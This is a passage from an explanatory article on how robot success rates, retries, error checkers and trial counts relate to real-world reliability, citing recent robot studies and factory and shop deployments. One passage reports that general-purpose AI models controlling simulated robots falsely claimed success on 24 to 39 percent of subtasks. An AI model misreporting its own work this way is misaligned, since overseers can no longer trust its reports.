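Five attempts achieve nearly as much as unlimited attempts would, so further improvement has to come from a better checker or better attempts. When the checker is accurate, the step's remaining failure rate is roughly (1 − α)(1 − p)/p. If the arm's success rate stays the same, each further nine of reliability for the step therefore requires one more nine of checker accuracy.

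Checkers that have been tested are still early in the march of nines. Thea's developers tested theirs, an AI model that reads images and text, on 90 moments from runs on three robots: 30 after a success, 30 after a failure and 30 in the middle of an action. The checker was right 93.3 percent of the time, or 1.2 nines. All six errors were false reports of success, two after a failure and four before the action had finished.

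The developers calculated that, with a checker that is 93 percent accurate, retries would raise the success rate on a five-step task from 33 to 91 percent if each attempt at a step succeeds 80 percent of the time. The calculation leaves out the risk that the checker will stop an action before it is finished, an error it made at a measured rate of 13 percent. If it checked each action three times while the action was under way, and the errors were independent, it would cut about a third of the actions short.

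AI models that judge their own work can do worse. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models that directly controlled simulated robots on 22 tasks. The share of attempted subtasks on which the models wrongly claimed success ranged from 24 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 39 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

### False alarms

A needless retry wastes time, and it can also undo finished work, as when a robot picks up a correctly placed glass and drops it. Suppose the checker rejects a share f of successes, and each needless retry ruins the result with probability s. The success rate with one recovery attempt is then

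p′ = p(1 − fs) + (1 − p)dr

If d and r are both 0.9, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent and one in five needless retries does damage, the checker raises a step's success rate from 90 percent to 97.2 percent. But it lowers a 99 percent success rate slightly, to 98.8 percent. In 1,000 attempts at the 99 percent step, the checker catches nine of the ten failures, and retrying fixes about eight of them. It also raises about 50 false alarms, and the needless retries that follow spoil about ten attempts that had succeeded.

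False alarms can outweigh the benefit of catching failures even when they do no damage. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated whether it is worthwhile to stop a simulated robot and reset the scene at every alarm. They assumed that a reset uses ten times the resources of a typical successful run. Even if a monitor caught every failure immediately, resetting would be worthwhile only if false alarms occurred on no more than 2 to 3 percent of successful runs. One real monitor caught 88 percent of failures but raised false alarms on 7 percent of successful runs, when the limit at its speed of detection was 1 percent. All the failures in this simulation were timeouts, and alarms would be worth more if they prevented breakages.

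### Making the same mistake twice

The detect-and-retry model assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Thea's developers consider this assumption cautious, because a good system can diagnose the failure and change its approach. A system that doesn't do this may fail again.

In Sharma and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 34 percent of subtasks on the first try and 50 percent after five or more. If every try had an independent 34 percent chance of success, five tries would have completed 87 percent. False claims of success account for some of the gap, because a model doesn't retry a subtask it has reported as finished. Uneven difficulty could account for the rest, as it did for robots in easy and hard homes. If the model succeeded on 68 percent of tries at half the subtasks and never succeeded at the other half, it would also complete 34 percent on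 the first try and 50 percent after five.

A retry may not help if it repeats the same movement. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), an AI agent writing a robot's control code added a second grasp after a miss. The runs became longer but no more successful, because the second grasp approached from the same angle and depth as the first. The agent then varied the approach, which reduced the misses. But the number it changed in the code also controlled where the robot put the cube, so the placements shifted by 1.5 centimeters.

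Mistaken beliefs cause the same trouble. *AquaMend* (2026) tested ways to recover when a robot or similar agent acts on a false belief about its surroundings. Retrying without checking the belief succeeded in 25 percent of episodes, while starting over succeeded in 80 percent.

Sometimes a plain retry is good enough. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a cheap home-built arm move a cube into a tray and back for 51 minutes. Attempts to place the cube right after a failed placement succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as the overall rate of 28 out of 47. The failures showed no sign of clustering, though 13 attempts are too few to establish that they were independent. Small differences in the cube's position may have made each attempt a new one.

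A change of approach can rescue many runs that a plain retry can't. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted the simulation from saved moments in 66 failed runs of one robot control model. Only 14 runs had a saved moment from which carrying on gave at least an even chance of success. That number rose to 34 of the 66 when the robot could also stop, back away and, if it was gripping something, let go before carrying on.

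The winners of a 2025 contest for robots in simulated homes had trained their system on clean demonstrations, in which almost nobody reopened a gripper after a missed grasp. Their robot would close its gripper on air and get stuck. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), a simple rule that opened the gripper whenever it was closed at the wrong stage of a task roughly doubled the success rate on some tasks. The control software in *RegenHarness* (2026) can forbid a robot to repeat a failed action without new evidence, and it limits the number of recovery actions.

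### Failures that can't be retried

Retries can't help when a failure is irreversible, as when a robot shatters a glass or a car crashes. If 2 percent of attempts at a step fail this way, retries can't raise its success rate above 98 percent, because 2 percent of first attempts can't be retried. A task with 20 such steps in a row can succeed at most 67 percent of the time.

If each attempt succeeds with probability a, fails irreversibly with probability b and otherwise allows a retry, the success rate with a perfect checker and unlimited attempts is a/(a + b). This is usually a little lower than 1 − b, because each retry brings another chance of irreversible failure. For b = 0.02, the success rate is 97.8 percent when a = 0.9 and 96.2 percent when a = 0.5. Raising it above 1 − b requires making irreversible failures rarer, which retries cannot do.

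*AquaMend* includes 1,200 episodes with irreversible actions. Four recovery methods of differing sophistication all succeeded in exactly half of them. When a repair would have required undoing an irreversible action, the methods escalated the problem instead of attempting the repair.

Whether a mistake is irreversible depends on the robot and its surroundings. Telrandhe and Sharma's robot arm sometimes knocked the cube out of reach, and a person had to put it back. A robot on wheels could have driven over and fetched it.

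### Real robots with and without recovery

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison on real robots. The researchers gave two-armed robots four jobs: packing a pencil into a box, stacking rings on a peg in order of size, drawing mahjong tiles, and discarding them. A program monitored the robots for problems and called a separate control model trained for repairs, such as pushing down a stuck ring. The researchers ran 20 trials of each job in each of three configurations.

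| Configuration | Pencil box | Rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original control model | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 23.8% |
| After training on the robots' successes and human corrections | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Same model, with recovery | 85% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

With recovery, failures fell from 18 in 80 trials to 10 in 80, a gain of a quarter of a nine, compared with about half a nine from the extra training. With 80 trials each, chance alone could produce a difference this large. Recovery helped most with the pencil box and the rings, where one misplaced object blocks everything after it.

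*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with 100 trials on each of four two-armed jobs such as stacking bowls and passing toys. The system compares the positions of the gripper, the object and the target, and triggers a correction when they don't match. It raised average success from 30.8 to 50.0 percent with one control model and from 18.8 to 31.3 percent with another. These gains are too large to be chance, but they come to only 0.14 and 0.07 of a nine. Success at stacking two cubes was still only 14 percent with the better model, up from 2 percent.

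This test did not isolate the effect of recovery, because the full system had also trained on demonstrations of corrections, while the baseline had trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues tested run-time corrections and the new training separately on five simulated tasks. Average success was 31.6 percent with neither, 35.8 percent with only run-time corrections, 40.8 percent with only the new training, and 54.8 percent with both. Run-time corrections therefore added 14 percentage points when the robot had trained on corrections, but only 4.2 when it had not. On three simulated tasks, returning the robot to the previous stage and repeating the step, without any special correction, raised success only from 39.7 to 45.7 percent, while the full system reached 64.0 percent.

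### Which jobs can buy nines with retries

Retries suit jobs where failures are easy to see and do no harm, and where the next attempt differs from the last. Clearing a pile of objects is one such job. In *GraRe* (2026), 21 of the 25 attempts that followed a failed grasp succeeded. The robot chose each grasp from a new view of the pile, and a failed grasp often moved the object.

Retrying helps less with precise work. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined 12,163 failed actions by GPT-6 Astra on 12 sets of robot tasks. The model eventually recovered from 64 percent of failed grasps, but from only 36 percent of failures to line up an object with its target, such as a plug with a socket, and 30 percent of cases in which a tool made contact but had no effect. Those last two figures hardly rose after 30 further actions. A robot that can't place a plug to within a millimeter won't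 gain that precision by trying again.

Retries also take time, although a reliable robot needs few of them. In the detect-and-retry model, a robot with p = 0.85 and a 90 percent accurate checker makes an average of 1.28 attempts per step. But failed attempts tend to be slow, because the robot often keeps trying until its time runs out. When Telrandhe and Sharma's arm simply tried again after each failure, the 21 percent of attempts that failed took up 27 percent of the running time.

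Checking and repairing take time too. Liu and colleagues' monitor checked for problems every ten seconds and typically took 4.5 seconds to return a result. A repair could then last 50 seconds, with pauses of about 5.5 seconds to see whether it had worked. A single failure could add more than a minute to a job with a three-minute limit. The geometric checks in Xiao and colleagues' system took only a quarter of a second. Either method is fast enough for a robot folding towels overnight, but on a conveyor that brings a new part every four seconds, the slower check would finish after the part had gone.

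## What a success rate means for a robot that runs all day

A company that buys a robot will notice how often it stops, which depends on the robot's speed as well as its success rate. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts needs help on average every five days if it makes 20 attempts a day, but every 50 minutes if it makes one every 30 seconds.

### Failures per shift

A robot that moves a part from a bin to a tray every 30 seconds makes 960 attempts in an eight-hour shift. If its success rate per attempt is p, the expected number of failures per shift is 960 × (1 − p). The average running time between failures is c/(1 − p), where c is the cycle time, or the time one attempt takes.

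| Success rate per attempt | Failures per eight-hour shift | Running time between failures | Shifts with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96 | 5 minutes | almost none |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 minutes | almost none |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 8.3 hours | 38% |
| 99.99% | 1 in ten shifts | 83 hours | 91% |

The table assumes that the robot restarts immediately after each failure. If a person needs two minutes to clear each one, a robot with a 90 percent success rate runs for five minutes, stops for two and starts again. It has about 69 failures in a shift instead of 96, but it moves only about 620 parts instead of 864.

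A faster robot needs a higher success rate to run as long without failing. In *The 99.9% Chasm*, Gonzalez describes a warehouse robot that picks 600 items an hour and fails 5 percent of the time, or 30 times an hour. At 99.9 percent, the same robot would fail every 100 minutes on average, while the robot with the 30-second cycle would run for more than eight hours between failures. Gonzalez writes for Nomagic, which sells picking robots and promotes them as reliable, but the arithmetic is correct.

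In April 2026 the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT (2026) announced that its G2 robots were loading tablet computers into test machines at a factory in Nanchang. It reported an output of about 3,000 units per shift and a success rate of "over 99%", but a copy of the announcement distributed by the Australian news agency AAP has "over 99.9%". The first rate would mean up to 30 failures per shift, and the second up to three.

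A 99.9 percent success rate fits the headline of CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) better than 99 percent does. At the announced top speed of 310 units an hour, the robot would handle about 2,500 units in eight hours. At 99 percent, it would fail about 25 times, and a run without any failures would be practically impossible. At 99.9 percent, about one eight-hour run in 12 would have no failures. But a company may not count a failure as an error if the robot corrects it.

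### How many robots one person can tend

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, offer a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can operate, a number they call fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work before it needs attention (the neglect time) and how much effort the person then has to spend on it. If effort is measured in minutes,

fan-out = (neglect time + attention time) / attention time

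A robot that runs for five minutes and then needs two minutes of help has a seven-minute cycle, so one attendant can look after 7/2, or 3.5, such robots. While the attendant helps one robot, the others run, and each needs help again just as its turn comes.

| Success rate per attempt | Robots per attendant, at most | The same with a one-minute walk to each failure | Attendants needed per 100 robots, at least |
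|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 29 |
| 99% | 26 | 18 | 4 |
| 99.9% | about 250 | about 170 | 0.4 |

*A 30-second cycle and two minutes to clear each failure.*

The second nine saves about 25 attendants per 100 robots, the third saves between three and four, and a fourth would save less than half an attendant. If each nine takes the same amount of work, as in the march of nines, the savings in wages soon no longer cover the cost of the next nine. A buyer who still wants a fourth nine probably has another reason, such as the cost of damage.

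An attendant can manage fewer robots than the table suggests, because several robots sometimes need help at once. Suppose one attendant looks after 26 robots with a 99 percent success rate. The robots fail at random moments, and the time needed to clear a failure varies randomly, with an average of two minutes. By the standard formula for machines that share one repairer, about 22 of the 26 will be running on average, compared with 25 if failures never overlapped. With only 20 robots, 18 will be running, so the last six robots add only four to the number at work.

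Attendants also misjudge how long a robot can work alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish between the time a robot can actually work alone and the time its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle. The worse the operator's estimate, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit. In their experiment, the two most common fan-out formulas both gave numbers that were too high.

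The formula treats all failures as equal, though some do far more harm than a two-minute delay. If a robot breaks a drink bottle, for example, that drink can't be sold even if an attendant arrives within a minute. According to 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026), a report from the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, a well-known convenience store chain once tried to have robots sell goods at night. The robots couldn't hold glass bottles wet with condensation and kept smashing them, and the chain gave up the project.

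On a production line, one failure can stop many machines. If ten robots work in sequence with no stock of parts between them, all ten have to succeed for a product to get through. If each robot succeeds 99 percent of the time, the product rule gives the line a success rate of about 90 percent. The line therefore stops about every five minutes, as often as a single robot with a 90 percent success rate.

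Automatic recovery lets one attendant look after more robots. If the robot with the 90 percent success rate recovers from four out of five failures on its own, it needs a person every 25 minutes instead of every five, and the upper limit rises from 3.5 robots to about 13.

### Why a benchmark score may not last

All these calculations assume that the success rate from a test still holds on the 900th attempt of a shift. Most tests can't show whether it does, because they consist of separate episodes, and the scene is reset after each one. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, has 50 fixed starting states for each task, according to *SEAR* (2026). In the real-robot tests in *PathTime-VLA* (2026), each version of the control model had 20 trials per task, with the same starting positions and reset procedure. This is a good way to compare control models, because each faces the same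 situations.

A robot at work starts each attempt with whatever the last one left behind. Suppose that after every cycle it puts an empty tray back one millimeter to the left of where it picked it up, and that it can no longer find the tray once it is two centimeters out of place. With a 30-second cycle, the robot will fail after ten minutes. If the one-millimeter error is equally likely to be to the left or the right, the errors partly cancel out, and the tray takes an average of 400 cycles, or three hours and 20 minutes, to drift that far. If testers reset the tray after every cycle, it would never be more than a millimeter out of place, and the robot might score 100 percent.

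Several studies have found that control models do worse when things are out of place. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the LIBERO tasks in seven ways. When the arm started from a different position, it strayed from its path and ended up in the wrong place, and when the objects had moved, the models failed to locate them. The problem has shrunk, at least for some models. In *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), the robot foundation model π0.5 succeeded on one group of these tasks 84.9 percent of the time when the arm's starting position changed and 69.7 percent when the camera moved, both higher than the rates for the models in the original study.

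*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested a harsher change on real robots, moving the target a short distance and putting another object in its old place. Both models tested did much worse, which suggests that they relied partly on where things usually were. A robot whose own mistakes rearrange its workplace could have the same problem.

A robot doesn't have to repeat memorized movements. The control model in *RageVLA* (2026) receives a list of the objects in view and their positions, and it succeeds in scenes that the researchers deliberately disturbed. When they swapped the positions in the list, the robot followed the false positions and failed, so it was clearly using the list. Such a model should cope better with a drifting tray, though only a long run would show for how long.

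Hourly output figures can wrongly suggest that a robot worked continuously. *PathTime-VLA* calculates an hourly rate from 20 separate trials, counting 60 seconds for each failure. If 18 trials succeed in 20 seconds each, the formula gives 135 tasks an hour. If people also spent 30 seconds resetting the scene after every trial, the true rate would be 60. *ALOE* (2026) states that its throughput figures leave out reset and setup time. Researchers can still use such figures to compare methods, but a buyer can't use them to plan a shift.

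A large rise in output can also leave the time between failures almost unchanged. In *π∗0.6* (2025), practice on real robots more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. A robot that works twice as fast and fails half as often per attempt still fails just as often per hour, so its attendant is as busy as before. The researchers also released time-lapse videos of the robots working for several hours, which are better evidence of endurance than a score from separate episodes.

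### An hour of continuous work

*Habilis-β* (Kang, Park and colleagues, February 2026) measured continuous work directly. The study, by Tommoro Robotics, compared the company's own robot foundation model, also called Habilis-β, with π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. In each test, a robot repeated its task for an hour, and people or the simulator intervened only when it couldn't continue. The researchers counted the tasks completed per hour and divided the running time by the number of interventions to get the mean time between interventions.

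In simulation, a two-armed robot emptied a small bin into a large one, placed a pair of shoes, or stacked three bowls. It had 15 seconds for each of the first two tasks and 30 for the bowls. Running out of time counted as an intervention, and the simulator reset the scene. The researchers ran each task for an hour with three random seeds and averaged the results.

The real-world test used a humanoid robot with two grippers. It took an object from each of two bins, waited for an open box to come past on a conveyor, and dropped both objects into it. Both bins were full at the start of the hour and together held more than 100 objects in random heaps that shifted with every grasp. An intervention was either a timeout or an abort, in which the operator stopped the robot because it needed outside help to recover. If the robot picked up the wrong number of objects, it could correct the mistake,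 and the attempt counted as a failure only if time ran out.

The operators also helped the robots by shuffling the objects in the bins after five interventions in a row, in case the heap had become unusually difficult. They refilled bins that were less than a tenth full if the robot had failed three times in a row.

| Model and training | Simulation: tasks per hour | Simulation: time between interventions | Simulation: success rate | Real robot: tasks per hour | Real robot: time between interventions | Real robot: success rate |
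|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, ordinary episodes | 1.2 | 20.4 s | 0.5% | 33 | 53.7 s | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, play and repeated cycles | 5.0 | 20.6 s | 2.1% | 63 | 78.2 s | 57.7% |
| π0.5, ordinary episodes | 120.5 | 30.5 s | 47.8% | 19 | 46.1 s | 19.6% |
| π0.5, play and repeated cycles | 207.1 | 49.9 s | 69.3% | 79 | 94.6 s | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β without speed training | 250.5 | 72.4 s | 76.8% | – | – | – |
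| Habilis-β | 572.6 | 39.2 s | 78.5% | 124 | 137.4 s | 82.7% |

On the real robot, Habilis-β completed 124 tasks in the hour and needed help about 26 times, or once every 137 seconds. At that rate, an eight-hour shift would need about 210 interventions. If each took two minutes, one attendant could look after two such robots at best. The robot made an attempt about every 24 seconds, so it would need a success rate of 99.9 percent to run for an average of 6.7 hours without help.

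The simulated times between interventions are harder to interpret, because they can't fall much below the time limits. A robot that failed every attempt would need an intervention every 15 seconds on two tasks and every 30 seconds on the third, an average of 20 seconds. GR00T N1.5, which almost never succeeded in simulation, scored 20.4 seconds. Habilis-β scored 39.2 seconds, less than twice the average for a robot that always fails.

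Speed also shortens the time between interventions. To make Habilis-β faster, the researchers thinned out the parts of its training demonstrations in which the arms moved freely and kept the full detail where they handled objects. In simulation, this more than doubled the number of tasks per hour and slightly raised the success rate, but the time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds because the robot made more attempts and reached its next failure sooner. Olsen and Goodrich had warned about the reverse case, in which designers lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing it down. Counting interventions per completed task would avoid both problems. On the real robot, Habilis-β needed about one intervention for every five completed tasks.

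The training data made a large difference. Ordinary demonstrations end as soon as the task succeeds, so they don't show how one task leads into the next. Kang and colleagues report that in their early experiments, models trained on such demonstrations could score well on single trials but deteriorated rapidly when repeating the task. They therefore recorded about ten hours of people operating the robot through one cycle after another without a reset. They also used "play" data, in which people moved objects around with no set task and often had to regrasp or reposition them.

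Training on both play and repeated cycles raised π0.5 from 19 to 79 tasks an hour on the real robot and doubled its time between interventions. The data therefore accounts for 60 of the 105 tasks per hour that separate π0.5 with ordinary training from Habilis-β in the company's headline comparison, which is more than the rest of the system contributes. The researchers introduced both kinds of data together, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

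The real-robot results also don't show how much a test with separate episodes would have overstated performance, because every model worked continuously. The simulation is a weaker test of drift because a new object appeared in a random position after each success. The robot had to continue from wherever its arms had ended up, but it didn't have to work in a scene it had gradually disarranged.

### A factory and a shop

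A factory can prevent much of this drift by building the reset into the line. At the Nanchang factory, AGIBOT's robots take each tablet from a conveyor and place it in a test machine, so one tablet has little effect on the next. After a six-day livestream from the factory in June 2026, AGIBOT (2026) reported 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours, with a success rate of 99.99 percent. At that rate, the whole group of robots would have failed six or seven times, or about once every ten hours.

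紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026) applies the same 99.99 percent success rate to 17,625 operations, which would mean about two failures. But AGIBOT gives that number as the line's output. The robots worked at four test stations, so the larger number probably counts the tasks at each station separately. The news report also says the robots needed no "continuous" human intervention, so they may have had occasional help.

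AGIBOT tried a much less orderly workplace in November. Six G2 robots worked from 10 a.m. on 2 November to 10 a.m. the next day in a convenience store in Shanghai that was open to customers. As Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) reports, AGIBOT counted 1,730 completed tasks:

| Task | Number completed |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and delivering goods | 369 |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 |
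| Making coffee | 147 |
| Clearing tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |

The greetings, two fifths of the total, required no handling of objects, and some of the patrols may not have either. Each robot completed one task every five minutes on average, a tenth of the pace in the 30-second example, though the robots often had to wait for customers. The pace hardly changed during the run. 东方财富网's *智元6台精灵G2便利店在岗4.5小时 累计完成337项任务* (2026) gives 337 tasks for the first four and a half hours, or 75 an hour, compared with 71 an hour for the rest. But patrols per hour doubled, while table clearing and hot food each fell by about half, so the steady total can't show whether the robots kept up their performance at any one job.

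Ren Guanghui, a vice president at AGIBOT's research center, told Gasgoo that the company had tracked success rates, how often people took over and how long the robots took to recover. The published results include only task counts and verdicts. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) says it is also unclear whether individual robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human help. Without the number of interventions, nobody can compare the shop's results with those of the Habilis-β test.

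AGIBOT presented the day as a job trial, and four of the six robots "passed probation". According to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), a promotional account of the livestream, the robots were judged on time on duty, number of customers served, performance across the four periods of the day, and customer ratings. Passing therefore depended on more than reliability. The robot that served hot food passed even though it sometimes dropped corn cobs, while the shelf-stocking robot failed because it was slow and seldom took the initiative.

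The cleaning robot also failed. During the livestream, it mistook a customer's food for trash and threw it away. On the night shift, with no human manager in the store, it came across a full trash can, left its route and wandered out of the store. A robot cannot fix either kind of mistake by trying again, and a grasping test would not have caught them.

Ren told Securities Times that orders had failed and robots had got in each other's way early on. He declined to say when unattended robots would be common, but said it would depend partly on how many robots each maintenance worker could support. A worker may be able to support far fewer robots in shops than in a factory, because of the travel. If each of the six robots needed a visit for one of its 288 daily tasks, a success rate of 99.65 percent, and each visit took an hour including travel, the shop would need six hours of a technician's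 time every day.

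## How many trials it takes to show a nine

A robot that succeeds in all 20 of its trials has a measured success rate of 100 percent, but about one in eight robots with a true failure rate of 10 percent would also succeed in all 20. Each further nine makes failures ten times rarer, so it takes about ten times as many trials to show as the one before, even if the improvement itself was easy to achieve.

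### Counting clean trials

By the product rule, a robot that fails at a constant rate f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of n successes in a row, if its trials are independent. For 20 trials, that is 36 percent if f is 5 percent, 12 percent if f is 10 percent, and about 1 percent if f is 20 percent. By convention, statisticians rule out failure rates that would give such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so

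f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n for all but the shortest tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the bound as 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50. Twenty clean trials are therefore too few to show even one nine, a 90 percent success rate, which requires 29 clean trials.

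The 95 percent means that over many such tests, the bound will be too low at most 5 percent of the time. The chance that a particular robot is better than its bound also depends on what its developers knew about it beforehand.

If the robot fails during the test, the bound is the failure rate at which it would have a 5 percent chance of failing that many times or fewer. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this calculation to certify control programs that learned by trial and error.

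| Success rate to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with three failures | Running time with no failures, at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 76 | 15 minutes |
| 99% | about 300 | about 470 | about 770 | 2.5 hours |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 7,800 | 25 hours |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 78,000 | 10 days |

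A good robot can easily fail a test that allows no failures. With a true success rate of 99.5 percent, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that its success rate is at least 99 percent, it would need a test of about 1,900 trials that allows 12 failures.

AGIBOT's six-day livestream had six or seven failures in 64,828 tasks, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.02 percent. If the tasks were independent, that is enough to show well over three nines of reliability, but not quite four.

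### What robot benchmarks can detect

Most studies of real robots are too small to show two nines on any single task. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per task for each model. Nvidia's GR00T N1, for example, had 15 trials per task, three with each of five objects. None of the 13 papers gave confidence intervals. The Toyota Research Institute was more careful and ran 50 real trials per task and condition in its 2025 study of large robot models.

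Many newer evaluations are no larger. *WISE* (2026), *LAPT-Scale* (2026) and *NoTVLA* (2025) each ran 20 trials per real task, and *NoTVLA* describes its trials as "deployment sanity checks". *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) ran 30. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tested how well GPT-6 Astra could control a robot, ran three.

| Evaluation | Trials per task | Upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect score | Chance that a 90% robot gets a perfect score | Chance that a 99% robot does |
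|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM4Robot-Bench* | 3 | 63% | 73% | 97% |
| GR00T N1 | 15 | 18% | 21% | 86% |
| *WISE*, *LAPT-Scale*, *NoTVLA* | 20 | 14% | 12% | 82% |
| *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding* | 30 | 9.5% | 4% | 74% |
| Toyota Research Institute | 50 | 5.8% | 0.5% | 61% |

Comparing two robots takes more trials than these studies ran. According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 trials per robot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 60 percent success rate and a 70 percent one. The same formula gives about 100 trials per robot for 90 against 99 percent, 280 for 95 against 99, and 1,060 for 99 against 99.9.

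A comparison of two robots with 20 trials each would usually miss a difference of a whole nine. Even if the better robot never fails, the other has to fail at least five times for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard exact test. A robot with a 90 percent success rate fails that often 4 percent of the time. With 50 trials each, the test would detect the difference between 90 and 99 percent about a quarter of the time.

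A single robot's score is just as uncertain. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that 90 percent success over 70 trials is compatible with a true rate from 80.5 to 95.9 percent, and that narrowing the range to about two points either way takes 1,030 trials. The company's simulated benchmark, *RoboLab* (2026), runs only ten trials on each of its 120 tasks. The overall average is fairly precise, but a buyer usually has one task in mind, and the paper recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

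Researchers can compare robots with fewer trials if they record more than success or failure. Arkhangelskiy also recorded how long each success took, and with 25 to 30 trials per object could tell the models apart in two of three closely matched pairs. He estimated that detecting a five-point difference using success rates alone would take 600 to 1,500 paired trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) scored partial progress and stopped each comparison as soon as the evidence was sufficient, which cut the number of trials by up to 70 percent. Both methods help show which robot is better, but they are much less useful for showing that a robot succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, because the speed of its successes is weak evidence of how often it will fail.

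Automation reduces the labor needed for large tests. *Physical AI* describes AutoEval, a test cell that ran about 850 drawer-opening and drawer-closing trials a day with three human interventions. At that pace, 3,000 trials take about three and a half days. But AutoEval's developers began using its automatic scorers once they were more than 95 percent accurate, and its automatic resets once they succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. A scorer that wrongly failed 1 percent of successes would report about 30 failures in 3,000 trials from a perfect robot, so testing for three nines requires a scorer that is at least 99.9 percent accurate.

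### GEN-1's unbroken runs

In April 2026 the startup Generalist announced GEN-1, a robot foundation model with an average success rate of 99 percent. The average seems to cover folding boxes, servicing robot vacuums and packing phones. The previous model, GEN-0, scored 81, 50 and 62 percent on these tasks, which matches the 64 percent average that Generalist gives for comparison. Generalist doesn't say in the announcement how many trials the percentages are based on, but it does report how many times in a row GEN-1 completed several tasks without intervention.

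| Task | Unbroken run | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a run at exactly 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | 1 in 70 million |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% | 42% |

The box run is consistent with a 99 percent success rate but doesn't prove it. It is also unclear whether each run was a test of fixed length or the best stretch of a longer session. A robot that folded boxes continuously with exactly 99 percent success would need about 650 boxes, on average, to get its first 200 successes in a row. At GEN-1's 12 seconds per box, that would take a little over two hours. If Generalist reported its best stretch, the bounds in the table are too low.

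At a 99 percent success rate, it would take about seven billion blocks on average to get the first run of 1,800 successes, or more than two centuries at one block a second. GEN-1's success rate at packing blocks must therefore be far above 99 percent, even if its run was the best stretch picked from a longer record. If the run was a fixed test, it shows a success rate of at least 99.83 percent, or 2.8 nines, under the tested conditions. Showing three nines would have taken another 1,200 blocks without a failure.

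The company counted interventions but not drops that the robot corrected itself, so the failure rate per grasp may be higher. Block packing also isn't one of the three tasks that seem to make up the 99 percent average, so its record doesn't show how reliably the robot handles phones. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99 percent and that some jobs need more than that.

### Miles without a death

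Driving requires so many nines that road tests become impractically long. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, treats each mile as a trial. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show a rate no higher than that, self-driving cars would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time of the report, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Its successor, Waymo, has since driven hundreds of millions.

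A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would pass even this test only 5 percent of the time, because it would average three deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed if the cars sometimes fail.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
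| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*The last row allows an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 20 percent improvement.*

The 11 billion miles would take the same 100 cars about 500 years. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than people, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

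*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and two companies had used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposed a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which doesn't depend on a normal distribution, and it matters little for RAND's estimates of a 20 percent improvement, which involve dozens of deaths.

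### When old trials stop counting

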